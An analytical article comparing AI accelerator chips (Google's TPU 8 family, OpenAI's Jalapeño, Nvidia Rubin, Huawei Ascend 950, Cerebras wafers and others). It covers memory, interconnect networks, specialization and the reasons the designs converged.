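The TPU 8i has three times as much SRAM as the TPU 8t, and most of the known figures for other chips are in between. The chips differ more in how data gets into the SRAM. On the TPUs, Trainium3 and Maia 200, software plans the transfers. On GPUs, hardware controls a large cache that all the cores share, and each core also has a smaller memory that programs can control directly.

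Jalapeño's caches depend on prefetching, or requesting data before a core needs it. Its cores can also execute instructions out of order, so one late piece of data needn't hold up everything behind it. Shan and colleagues say this avoids some fixed delays, such as those when cores stop to wait for each other. Those delays matter most with small batches, when there is little work to hide them. But data may arrive late if the prefetching is bad, and programmers can't easily predict when. OpenAI uses its coding model, Codex, to search for kernels that prefetch well.

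Google wants the TPU 8i's SRAM to hold KV caches, so that decode doesn't have to fetch them from HBM. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, describes the SRAM as big enough to keep a model's active working set on the chip. Whether it is depends heavily on the model. Llama's cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, so the chip's 384 megabytes of SRAM would hold only around 1,200 tokens. The 1,024 active chips of a full TPU 8i group could hold about 1.2 million tokens, or nine conversations of 128,000 tokens. Models with smaller caches would do better, but for long conversations with many users, most of the cache would still have to be in HBM.

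The chips also handle sparsity differently. Nvidia suggests using it in attention. Rubin computes all the scores, then keeps two of every four in compressed form, so softmax and the multiplication by the values have half as many scores to process. Google's TPUs have no such feature, because a cell in a systolic array can't skip a zero without disturbing its neighbours. According to StorageReview, Amazon solved this on Trainium with a circuit in front of the array that matches each stored weight with the right input. The circuit takes up extra chip area, which Google apparently prefers to use for other purposes.

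### Scale-up networks

The chips differ most in how they connect to each other. This table shows the largest group of chips that each scale-up network can connect, along with its bandwidth. Where the company specifies a direction, the bandwidth is the total for both directions.

| Chip | Network | Chips in a group | Bandwidth per chip | Total HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | NVLink 6 | 72 | 3.6 TB/s | 21 TB |
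| MI455X | UALoE, over Ethernet | 72 | 3.6 TB/s | 31 TB |
| MTIA 400 | Ethernet | 72 | 1.2 TB/s | 21 TB |
| Trainium3 | NeuronLink | 144 | — | 21 TB |
| Jalapeño, one rack | Ethernet | 128 | 1.2 TB/s | 28 TB |
| Jalapeño, 16 racks | Ethernet | 2,048 | 0.4 TB/s | 442 TB |
| TPU 8i | Boardfly | 1,024 | 2.4 TB/s | 295 TB |
| Maia 200 | Ethernet | 6,144 | 2.8 TB/s | 1,330 TB |
| TPU 8t | 3D torus | 9,600 | 2.4 TB/s | 2,070 TB |

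Nvidia and AMD have ended up with very similar racks. Both connect 72 GPUs through switches at the same bandwidth per GPU. AMD's rack, called Helios, has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and six switch trays with two switches each. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 72 links per GPU, which works out to six links to each of the 12 switches. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch, and if a switch tray fails, the GPUs keep five-sixths of their bandwidth. A program on one GPU can directly read and write the memory of all the others.

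The main difference is that Nvidia controls NVLink, while AMD built UALoE on open Ethernet standards and can use switches from Broadcom. Nvidia can add features to both ends of the link. On Rubin, for instance, the receiving GPU can count incoming writes to detect when a transfer is complete, so the GPUs exchange fewer messages.

Google's TPU 8t chips are connected in a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each chip links to six neighbours and the last chip in every row connects back to the first. This suits training, where chips that have worked on different data must add up their results. Each chip can add its own result to a partial sum and pass the new sum to the next chip in the ring. A chip needs only six links however large the torus gets, so Google can connect 9,600 chips, with a combined peak of 121 exaflops. That is as much as 48 Rubin racks, though each TPU 8t has only about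 a third of Rubin's peak.

Optical circuit switches connect parts of the torus by redirecting light from one fibre to another, so Google can change which chips are neighbours without rewiring. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how Google can cut a pod into slices of different shapes for different jobs and, if a chip fails, connect a spare and restart the job from the last saved state.

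A torus is less suitable for mixture-of-experts models during inference. The experts are on many different chips, and a token may have to travel to any of them. Gupta and Mugazambi work out the longest path in a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips. Since every row wraps around, a message never has to go more than halfway along it:

$$\frac{8}{2}+\frac{8}{2}+\frac{16}{2}=16\ \text{hops}$$

The TPU 8i therefore uses a different network, Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight boards linked directly to one another by copper form a group, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. The full network has 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. No two chips are more than seven hops apart, while the average path in the torus is about eight hops. Google says Boardfly reduces latency by up to 50% in communication-heavy workloads. It is somewhat worse than the torus at passing data around rings, and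 it connects far fewer chips.

Jalapeño's network has two sets of links. Within a rack, copper cables connect 128 chips to six Broadcom switches. The second set, with a third of the bandwidth, connects up to 16 racks. OpenAI uses the faster links when chips share a single matrix multiplication and must exchange results constantly, and the slower ones to send tokens to experts in other racks. Shan and colleagues estimate that the scale-up network makes up about 10% of the system's cost, so connecting the extra racks seems cheap. The host CPUs are in a separate rack alongside, and the two racks together draw roughly 160 kilowatts.

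Four of the eight chips (the MI455X, Maia 200, MTIA 400 and Jalapeño) now use Ethernet for scale-up. Amazon has said that Trainium4, the successor to Trainium3, will support NVLink Fusion, which would let it use the same kind of network and racks as Nvidia's GPUs. Networks may therefore be converging on Ethernet and NVLink, with Google's remaining separate. But networks that use the same technology can still differ greatly in size. Meta connects 72 chips with Ethernet, while Microsoft connects over 6,000.

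The size of the group affects which models a chip can run well. A 10-trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights takes up 5 terabytes, which fits in any group in the table, so the larger groups aren't needed just to hold a model. They help more with training, and with storing extra copies of popular experts so that tokens don't queue for the same chip.

### Google's two designs

Google used to alternate roughly between chips for training and chips for inference. In 2026 it introduced one of each, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The 8i has 20% less peak speed than the 8t but 32% more memory bandwidth. The 8i is faster for workloads that perform fewer than about 1,550 operations per byte, and the 8t is faster above that. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the 8i would be faster with fewer than 390 users.

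The two also have different special-purpose circuits. The TPU 8t keeps Google's SparseCore, which collects scattered data from large tables. This is most important for recommendation models, but it also helps sort tokens by expert. The TPU 8i instead has a Collectives Acceleration Engine. When several chips share a calculation, they must add up their partial results before they can continue. The engine does this next to the network links, so the data doesn't travel to the compute dies or HBM first. Google says it cuts the on-chip delay of such steps by up to five times. These steps take a small part of the total time in training, but in decode each token needs many of them, with little arithmetic in between.

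The chips also have different design partners. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom is responsible for the TPU 8t and, as far as is known, MediaTek for the TPU 8i. An analyst at Bank of America thinks having two partners could reduce Google's cost per chip by up to 30%. Google may therefore have chosen two designs partly for commercial reasons, although the differences in memory and networking fit the technical explanation well.

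In November 2026 Google announced two more versions, neither of which needed a new compute die. The TPU 8i Max, which is for models with very long contexts, puts two TPU 8i chips in one package. Google promises twice the compute, SRAM and memory bandwidth, which would be about 20.2 petaflops and 17.2 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Its balance point is therefore the same as the TPU 8i's. The larger package brings Google closer to Nvidia and AMD without HBM4, with 58% of Rubin's dense peak and 78% of its bandwidth.

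The other version, the TPU 8tx, is for confidential inference. Companies and governments normally encrypt sensitive data in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt it to work with it. The TPU 8tx does this in hardware isolated from the rest of the system (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). The chip uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, but with AMD host processors instead of Google's own and Boardfly instead of the torus.

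So Google is selling its training chip for inference, in a system with an inference network. This fits Vahdat's statement that both original chips can run various workloads. On paper, using the wrong chip doesn't lose much performance. The TPU 8t has 76% of the TPU 8i's bandwidth for decode, and the TPU 8i has 80% of the TPU 8t's peak compute for training. The real losses are probably larger because the chips also differ in their networks and SRAM, but they are still much closer to each other than either is to Rubin.

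### One kind of chip or several?

Google's chips are less specialized than its marketing suggests. Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* tells customers that "you cannot rely on one-size-fits-all hardware". OpenAI, by contrast, calls Jalapeño a "balanced and fungible accelerator", meaning that any chip in the fleet can do any part of the work.

Google and OpenAI disagree less than they appear to about specialized chips. Both separate training from inference, since OpenAI's Jalapeño is only for inference. OpenAI argues against using separate chips for the two phases of inference, prefill and decode, and Google's TPU 8i also handles both.

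OpenAI's main concern is that the mix of work keeps changing. Suppose a company has 100 general inference chips that spend 40% of their time on prefill and 60% on decode. It could replace them with 40 prefill chips and 60 decode chips, each 30% faster at its own phase than a general chip. While the mix stays the same, the specialised fleet handles 30% more requests. But if prefill grows to 60% of the work, the 40 prefill chips, which do the work of 52 general ones, become the bottleneck. The fleet then handles 87% as many requests as the general chips would (52 ÷ 0.6), and more than half of its decode capacity is idle. In this example, the specialised fleet handles more requests than the general one only when prefill is between 22% and 52% of the work.

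A large shift in the balance between prefill and decode is plausible. A chatbot that writes long answers to short questions needs mostly decode, while an agent that reads whole code repositories and makes small changes needs a lot of prefill. Idle chips also use power. OpenAI points out that their memory and network links have to stay on, whereas Jalapeño can switch off the parts that a phase doesn't need.

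Another drawback of separate chips is that the KV cache has to move from the prefill chip to the decode chip. For a conversation of about 128,000 tokens with the Llama model, the cache is 42.9 gigabytes and takes 72 milliseconds to move at 600 gigabytes per second. This is minor compared with the ten seconds it takes to write 1,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second. Transfer time matters more for agents that make many short calls, and for speculative decoding, where the draft model and the large model exchange tokens at every step. Putting those two models on different chips could add as much time as drafting saves.

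However, Shan and colleagues note that Nvidia and AMD GPUs perform much better when operators assign some to prefill and others to decode, even though the GPUs are identical. Each group can then use the batch sizes and settings that suit its phase. They think separate pools can be better when demand is large, stable and predictable. An operator with identical chips can also move some between pools when the mix of work changes, which isn't possible if each pool uses a chip designed for its phase. Dividing identical chips this way seems like a sensible compromise for GPU buyers, and OpenAI could presumably do the same with Jalapeño if its workload became more stable.

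Nvidia has specialised its chips further than Google, first with Rubin CPX for prefill and later with a decode chip based on technology from the startup Groq. SemiAnalysis lists 20 dense petaflops and 2 TB/s for Rubin CPX, which gives it a balance point of 10,000 operations per byte, more than five times the TPU 8t's. An idle TPU 8t can run decode at about three-quarters of the TPU 8i's speed, while an idle Rubin CPX would run it at less than a tenth of Rubin's. OpenAI's objection therefore applies much more to Nvidia's approach than to Google's.

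## Why did the designs converge?

Competing companies could have ended up with similar chips for at least five reasons. They may run the same kind of model, face the same physical constraints, buy from the same suppliers, or learn from the same engineers and papers. Model designers may also choose whatever works well on existing chips. More than one of these reasons can be true, so the question is how much each contributes. Two examples help to separate them. OpenAI designed Jalapeño without an earlier chip of its own to build on, and the Chinese company Huawei has to make its Ascend chips without TSMC and with little foreign HBM.

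### One workload and the cost of moving data

If a shared workload drives convergence, a chip designed for different work should run language models poorly. Microsoft's first AI chip, Maia 100, seems to be an example. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Microsoft designed it more for image processing than for generative AI, and that the chip never ran production AI services at scale. Maia 100 already had matrix units and HBM, but its successor, Maia 200, has more than three times as much memory, and Microsoft uses it to serve OpenAI's models.

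Accelerators converged on matrix units because neural networks in general, not just transformers, depend on matrix multiplication. Google's first TPU was using its matrix unit in 2015, two years before Google researchers published the transformer, and earlier models for speech and images also consisted mostly of matrix multiplications. Companies now put so much HBM around the matrix units because of language models.

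Moving data takes time and energy, so designers everywhere have a reason to keep memory close to the processor. That reason alone would favor SRAM, which is closer than HBM, but large models don't fit in SRAM at a reasonable cost. We would therefore expect a company that can't get enough HBM to look for the nearest substitute and save its HBM for decode.

### Suppliers and people

Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the market for helping companies design custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom has worked with Google on seven generations of TPUs since 2014, and its other customers include OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance. Marvell has worked on Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. The customer typically designs the chip's logic, and the design partner turns it into a physical layout, adds circuits it has used before, such as high-speed network links, and arranges manufacturing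 with TSMC.

Licensed circuit blocks can make chips very similar. Amazon's Graviton5 and Microsoft's Cobalt 200, both general-purpose processors, use the same Neoverse V3 core from the British firm Arm, and TSMC makes both on a 3-nanometre process. The AI accelerators are less alike. They use nearly the same memory, but the companies design their own matrix units, which vary widely in number and size. This is roughly what one would expect if suppliers had much more influence on what surrounds the chip than on the circuits inside it.

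Shared knowledge could explain some of the internal similarities. Google described its systolic array in detail in 2017, and chip engineers often move between companies. If shared knowledge has a large effect, new chips should share design choices with earlier ones even where there were workable alternatives. For example, a systolic array can hold the weights still while inputs and running totals move, or hold the totals still while weights and inputs move. A new team might pick Google's arrangement because it suits the workload best or because it is the one the team's engineers are most familiar with.

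### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples was capsule networks, a kind of image model whose operations ran poorly on chips built for large matrix multiplications, so few researchers could find out how good such models might become.

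The transformer may have succeeded because it suited the available hardware. The recurrent networks it replaced processed a text one token after another, even in training. Patel and Singh attribute the transformer's rapid growth to attention, which handles all the tokens of a training text in parallel. This parallelism is a major advantage on a chip with thousands of multipliers.

Model designers are still adapting attention to the hardware, mainly by shrinking the KV cache. The original version, multi-head attention, needs the largest cache. Multi-query attention uses a single set of keys and values for all heads, which loses some quality. Grouped-query attention is a compromise that shares keys and values within groups of heads. Patel and Singh describe it as the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The table shows how large the cache would be under each version for Llama 3 with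 70 billion weights, which has 64 query heads, if the cache uses 16-bit numbers.

| Attention | Sets of keys and values | Cache at 4,096 tokens | Operations per byte of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 64 | 10.7 GB | 1 |
| Grouped-query (Llama's choice) | 8 | 1.3 GB | 8 |
| Multi-query | 1 | 0.17 GB | 64 |

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the key-value cache. This takes extra multiplications but saves memory reads, which is worthwhile on chips that can do around 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte. DeepSeek would have had little reason to invent it for chips with plenty of bandwidth and slow arithmetic.

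Hooker's argument makes the workload explanation partly circular. Chips are alike because they run similar models, and the models are similar because they had to run on those chips. The argument also implies that a company with unusual hardware will end up with unusual models.

### Jalapeño's blank slate

OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "blank-slate design" and says it took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. At Hot Chips, according to ServeTheHome, OpenAI dated the architecture concept to late 2024 and counted the nine months from the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic. Tape-out followed in November 2025, and OpenAI unveiled the chip in June 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI is already working on a second generation and has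 started planning a third.

Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, so neither team could have copied the other's finished chip. Yet both chips use HBM4, CoWoS packaging and N3P compute dies near the reticle limit. Jalapeño's matrix unit is a weight-stationary systolic array, like a TPU's.

The biggest departure is how the cores reach their memory. On a GPU, any core can read any part of the HBM, but the request must cross a complicated memory system that all the cores share. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes 64 core slices on Jalapeño, each with its own slice of HBM. Six HBM4 stacks have 192 channels, so an even split gives each core slice three channels, 3.4 gigabytes of memory and about 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. To multiply by a large weight matrix, the software can store one piece of the matrix in each slice's memory. Each core slice then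 reads its piece over a short path and computes part of the answer, and a dedicated network combines the parts. A second, more general network carries the remaining traffic.

Jalapeño's caches and out-of-order cores also reduce waiting. Its systolic arrays accept smaller matrix shapes than a TPU's, so they need less padding when the batch is small or a model has awkward dimensions. The chip's peak is 13.4 petaflops at 4 bits but only 3.4 at 8 bits, where Rubin is about five times as fast. The lower 8-bit speed seems acceptable for a chip that only runs finished models, provided they work well at 4 bits.

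### How good is Jalapeño?

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with two systems from Nvidia's previous generation, the GB200 and GB300, on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. ServeTheHome reports these results, with throughput per kilowatt of rated chip power:

| Model | Compared with | Highest throughput | Response time | Throughput at Nvidia's fastest speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.7 times shorter | 54 times |
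| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times shorter | 104 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times shorter | 56 times |

Jalapeño's lead in the last column is very large because a GPU at its fastest setting serves very few users and leaves most of its capacity idle, while Jalapeño can give many more users the same speed. The highest throughput is a better guide to the cost of a busy service. Jalapeño's lead on that measure fell to 1.5 times when the GB300 used speculative decoding on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño didn't.

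These numbers have several limitations. OpenAI supplied them all, although Shan and colleagues checked InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab. Each test request had about 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 tokens of output and no follow-up. That is much easier to tune for than long agent sessions, which also test how well a system stores and retrieves old KV caches. The models tested were neither the newest nor the largest open ones.

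OpenAI's way of counting power probably matters less. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* puts power for the whole system at 1.18 kilowatts for each Jalapeño and 2.55 for each GB300 chip. On those figures, the GB300 needs 2.2 times as much power, compared with 2 times by the chips' ratings, so Jalapeño's lead over it should grow slightly, although the article says the gaps narrow.

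The difference in memory matters more. The GB300 uses HBM3E and has 8 TB/s of bandwidth. Per watt, Jalapeño has almost four times the GB300's bandwidth and, in its revised version, 1.8 times its peak 4-bit speed. Newer memory and a newer manufacturing process could account for all of Jalapeño's lead in maximum throughput. Its results at very high speeds per user are harder to explain that way, but they fit OpenAI's claim that it removed fixed delays.

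Rubin is a fairer comparison because it also has HBM4. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt at about the same cost per token, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding, which they say can cut the cost per token by a factor of three to five. Both systems were at an early stage, so these results may change a lot. Rubin is already shipping in volume, while most of Jalapeño's planned production is for late 2027, when it will face newer competitors.

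### How blank was the slate?

OpenAI's Jalapeño is not a very independent test of convergence because its development had several links to Google. Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, previously led work on Google's TPU, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025). His team also used XLS, a hardware design language that Google developed and open-sourced. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design itself, with some help from Broadcom. But Broadcom's help included the physical implementation and networking, and it had been Google's partner for a decade.

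A team with TPU experience chose a TPU-like matrix unit, and a Broadcom customer got a die that TSMC made and packaged. These similarities would be likely even if several designs had suited the workload equally well.

The departures from the TPU are better evidence of the causes. Ho's team kept the systolic array and HBM but replaced the TPU's scratchpads and rearranged the path to memory, so it was not only repeating what it knew. It also knew of a real alternative to HBM, because OpenAI buys computing capacity from Cerebras, whose chips hold weights in SRAM. This suggests that OpenAI kept HBM because it suited the workload and not only out of habit, though HBM was presumably also the easiest choice for Broadcom to deliver.

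### Huawei without the usual suppliers

American export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of HBM to China. The restriction covers the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix because their production relies on American technology. Separate controls on lithography machines limit what Chinese factories can make. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for TSMC's N3P.

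The controls took time to have an effect. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before the rule came into force, and reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and Korean HBM. The 910C therefore isn't evidence of what Huawei would build without the usual suppliers. The Ascend 950, released in 2026 with SMIC dies, is better evidence.

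The Ascend 950 has the familiar kinds of compute circuits. Huawei's AI processors combine scalar and vector units with "cube" units, which specialise in matrix multiplication (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *MultiKernelBench*). In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, says the chip's number formats include the open formats MXFP8 and MXFP4 and an 8-bit format of Huawei's own. The 950 also supports a style of programming closer to that of Nvidia's GPUs. Huawei used chip area for this even while making the dies smaller, according to Epoch AI.

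Like many of its competitors, the 950 has two compute dies, but they are only about 400 mm² each, down from 665 mm² in the 910C, probably because smaller dies have better yields. In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect density, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 18% of 665 mm² dies. Unlike most of TSMC's customers, Huawei seems to have split its chip because it couldn't make large dies economically.

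Huawei sells the chip with two kinds of memory. Among the eight leading chips, Amazon's Trainium3 most closely matches the 950DT, the version for decode and training. The last row uses the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Prefill | Decode, training | Training, inference |
| Peak at 4 bits | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
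| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 144 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Balance point (operations per byte) | 1,250 | 500 | 510 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 46 | 114 | 140 |

Epoch AI's analysis implies that the 950DT has room for four memory stacks. Each would then hold 36 gigabytes, the same as the stacks in all eight leading chips. The resemblance is weaker at 8-bit precision, because Trainium3 is 2.5 times as fast.

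Huawei's 950PR is an exception to the pattern. Xu calls its memory a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR. In a picture that supposedly shows the chip, the memory is too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The reason is probably supply, since China's largest memory maker, CXMT, could produce plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 but very little HBM. Huawei put the slower memory in a chip for prefill and saved its HBM for decode.

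Packaging is the least certain part of the comparison. Memory as fast as the 950DT's normally needs thousands of fine wires to the compute dies, so the chip presumably uses an interposer or silicon bridges, as CoWoS does. Large Chinese packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, could do this work. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, that version doesn't need such dense wiring for its memory.

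Few of Huawei's chips have real HBM and no foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026, half are 950PRs and 29% are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only 16% are 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 5% are 950DTs with smuggled HBM. These estimates are rough, especially for smuggling. According to CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), analysts expect volume supply of the 950DT to start in late 2026 or early 2027, limited mainly by production capacity.

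Huawei is trying to get closer to the standard design. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as Rubin, and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will also present a custom HBM design in February 2027 with 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4. The design includes memory controllers in the stack, much like Nvidia's NVHBM. Huawei probably had the idea independently, because Nvidia announced NVHBM only in August 2026. Producing millions of these stacks will be much harder than presenting the design, and Epoch AI still expects HBM to limit Huawei's output in the near term.

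Huawei compensates for having less powerful chips than its competitors by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD has up to 8,192 chips, arranged in eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips per rack. Their combined peak 4-bit performance equals that of about 470 Rubin GPUs, which would fill six and a half racks. The drawback is that distant chips communicate more slowly than neighbours, so the software has to keep most traffic local.

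Chinese developers have started to adapt their models too. MiniMax moves part of its M4 model's KV cache to flash drives because the 950DT is short of HBM, according to Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*. Flash is far slower than HBM, so this should only work for parts of the cache that the model doesn't need at every step. MiniMax reports 1,589 tokens per second per chip, about the same as competing models on the GB300. The models differ as well as the chips, so this doesn't show that the 950DT is as fast as a GB300, which has twice its bandwidth. The use of flash fits Hooker's prediction that unusual hardware leads to unusual models.

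### Which explanations survive?

The workload and the time and energy needed to move data best explain both Huawei's and OpenAI's designs. Huawei lost access to TSMC and most foreign HBM, but still built matrix units and wanted fast memory beside them. It also gave up bandwidth where the roofline model predicts that doing so reduces performance least. OpenAI had access to every supplier, and its main changes brought data closer to the arithmetic units.

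Shared suppliers seem to determine who can build the standard design, and in what quantity, more than they explain why it became the standard. If they were the main cause of convergence, Huawei should have moved towards a different design after losing them, but it is spending heavily to replace them. Access to suppliers does explain many details, such as why Jalapeño and Rubin use the same process and package, and why half of Huawei's chips this year probably don't have real HBM.

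Neither case is much of a test of the role of shared knowledge. Ho's team had inside knowledge of the TPU. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, two years after Google's paper and while it could still use TSMC. Jalapeño's weight-stationary array may well owe something to its designers' past, but that past can't explain why they abandoned scratchpads. A cleaner test would need a capable team that had never studied a GPU or a TPU, and probably no such team exists.

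The hardware lottery is even harder to test, because both companies had to run transformers from the start. Attention variants and MiniMax's M4 are good evidence that developers adjust the details of their models to fit the memory they have, but much weaker evidence that a quite different kind of model would have done as well on different chips. Testing that would require training such a model at full scale on hardware that suits it, and few companies would pay for that while transformers keep improving on the chips they already own.

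## How have chips with other designs fared?

Several companies have run ordinary transformers on unusual chips. Most of these chips keep the weights in SRAM on the processor instead of HBM, so they don't need an interposer. The American company Cerebras has taken this idea furthest. In its August results, Cerebras (2026) told investors that it uses no HBM, no CoWoS packaging and no 3-nanometre wafers, all of which were in short supply.

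### A processor the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally cut a wafer into many dies, then spend money and power reconnecting some of them inside a package. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole. TSMC prints the same pattern repeatedly, one exposure at a time, and adds wires across the gaps where it would otherwise cut. The result is one processor of about 46,000 mm², more than 50 times the reticle limit.

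At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a processor that size would have about 46 defects, so almost no wafer would be free of them. Cerebras limits the damage by making the cores tiny. The current wafer, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores, and losing a few dozen does little harm if the network routes data around them.

Each Cerebras core has about 49 kilobytes of SRAM and only a few multipliers. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives 12 kilobytes of memory per multiply-add unit for the previous wafer, the WSE-2, or about four units per core. Cerebras therefore uses neither a large matrix unit nor HBM. Reusing each fetched number matters less when the memory is right next to the multiplier.

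The latest version, the WSE-3 Turbo, runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed. The table compares it with one Rubin GPU. The wafer's memory figures come from ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026), and its peak dense compute figure comes from The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

| | Rubin | WSE-3 Turbo |
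|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB HBM4 | 44 GB SRAM |
| Bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s |
| Time to read all of it | 13 ms | 0.001 ms |
| Dense peak at 16 bits | 4 petaflops | 25 petaflops |
| Balance point at 16 bits (operations per byte) | 180 | 0.6 |
| Power | 1.8–2.3 kW | 42–54 kW (estimates) |

With 16-bit weights, decode for a single user performs one operation per byte of weights read. That is far below Rubin's balance point but above the wafer's, so the wafer doesn't need a large batch to keep its multipliers busy.

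Cerebras's wafer-scale design also has disadvantages. TechInsights notes that the WSE-2 did less arithmetic per watt and per square millimetre than leading GPUs. The Turbo manages about 0.5 teraflops per watt at 16 bits, compared with roughly 2 for Rubin. This comparison is a bit unfair to Cerebras, because the wafer's power figure covers more of the surrounding equipment. Rubin also has well over 100 times as much memory per kilowatt.

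Memory capacity looks like the harder problem to fix. From the WSE-2 to the WSE-3, the number of transistors rose by 54% but SRAM by only 10%, from 40 to 44 gigabytes. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so newer manufacturing processes increase a chip's arithmetic capacity much more than its memory.

### How many wafers does a model need?

A trillion weights at 4 bits take up 500 gigabytes. That fills 12 Cerebras wafers, or four of the company's new CS-4 racks, which hold three wafers each. Two Rubin GPUs could store the same weights.

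Twelve wafers would leave only 28 gigabytes for all users' KV caches, so real deployments need more wafers. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters in 93 layers of about 16 gigabytes each. Of these layers, 24 use ordinary attention, and each gets its own wafer so that the wafer's remaining 28 gigabytes can hold caches. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the conversation instead of a growing cache, so two fit on one wafer. The total is 24 + 35 = 59 wafers, compared with 35 for the weights alone. A trillion-parameter model would need about 20 wafers in the same proportion.

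Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, reach similar numbers for the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. They estimate that, with a million-token context, the model needs at least around 20 wafers, or 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty wafers would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt, yet they hold only as much data as six Rubin GPUs.

A token passes through the wafers in order. Each wafer keeps its weights, and only the intermediate results move between wafers. While one wafer works on one user's token, the others work on other users' tokens, so none has to sit idle.

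Each hop between wafers takes about 2 microseconds, which is longer than a wafer needs to read its entire memory. For Kimi K3, 59 hops add up to 0.12 milliseconds, or 12% of the time available for each token at 1,000 tokens per second. On the previous system, the CS-3, each hop took 5 microseconds, so the same 59 hops would take up 30%. These delays are one reason a wafer with 2,000 times Rubin's bandwidth is far less than 2,000 times as fast.

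### Who buys the speed?

OpenAI is Cerebras's most important customer. Cerebras (2026) values their agreement, for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, at more than $20 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, a service tier that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware. According to Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, the tier runs at up to 750 tokens per second and was at first open only to selected customers. The Next Web puts this speed at roughly 14 times the model's normal rate.

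Cerebras claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. The Next Web notes that the comparison covers only one model, GPT-OSS 120B, and doesn't name the GPU systems. Xie and colleagues find the claim plausible. They expect the CS-4 to generate nearly 4,000 tokens per second per user on frontier models, compared with a realistic 100 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Their forecast may be too high, because they also put the CS-3 at 2,000, while OpenAI's service offered at most 750 before the CS-4 shipped.

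Cerebras promised in *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026) that the first CS-4 systems would ship in the third quarter. In November, 证券时报 reported in *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) that volume production was about to begin. The older CS-3 is therefore still the better-proven system.

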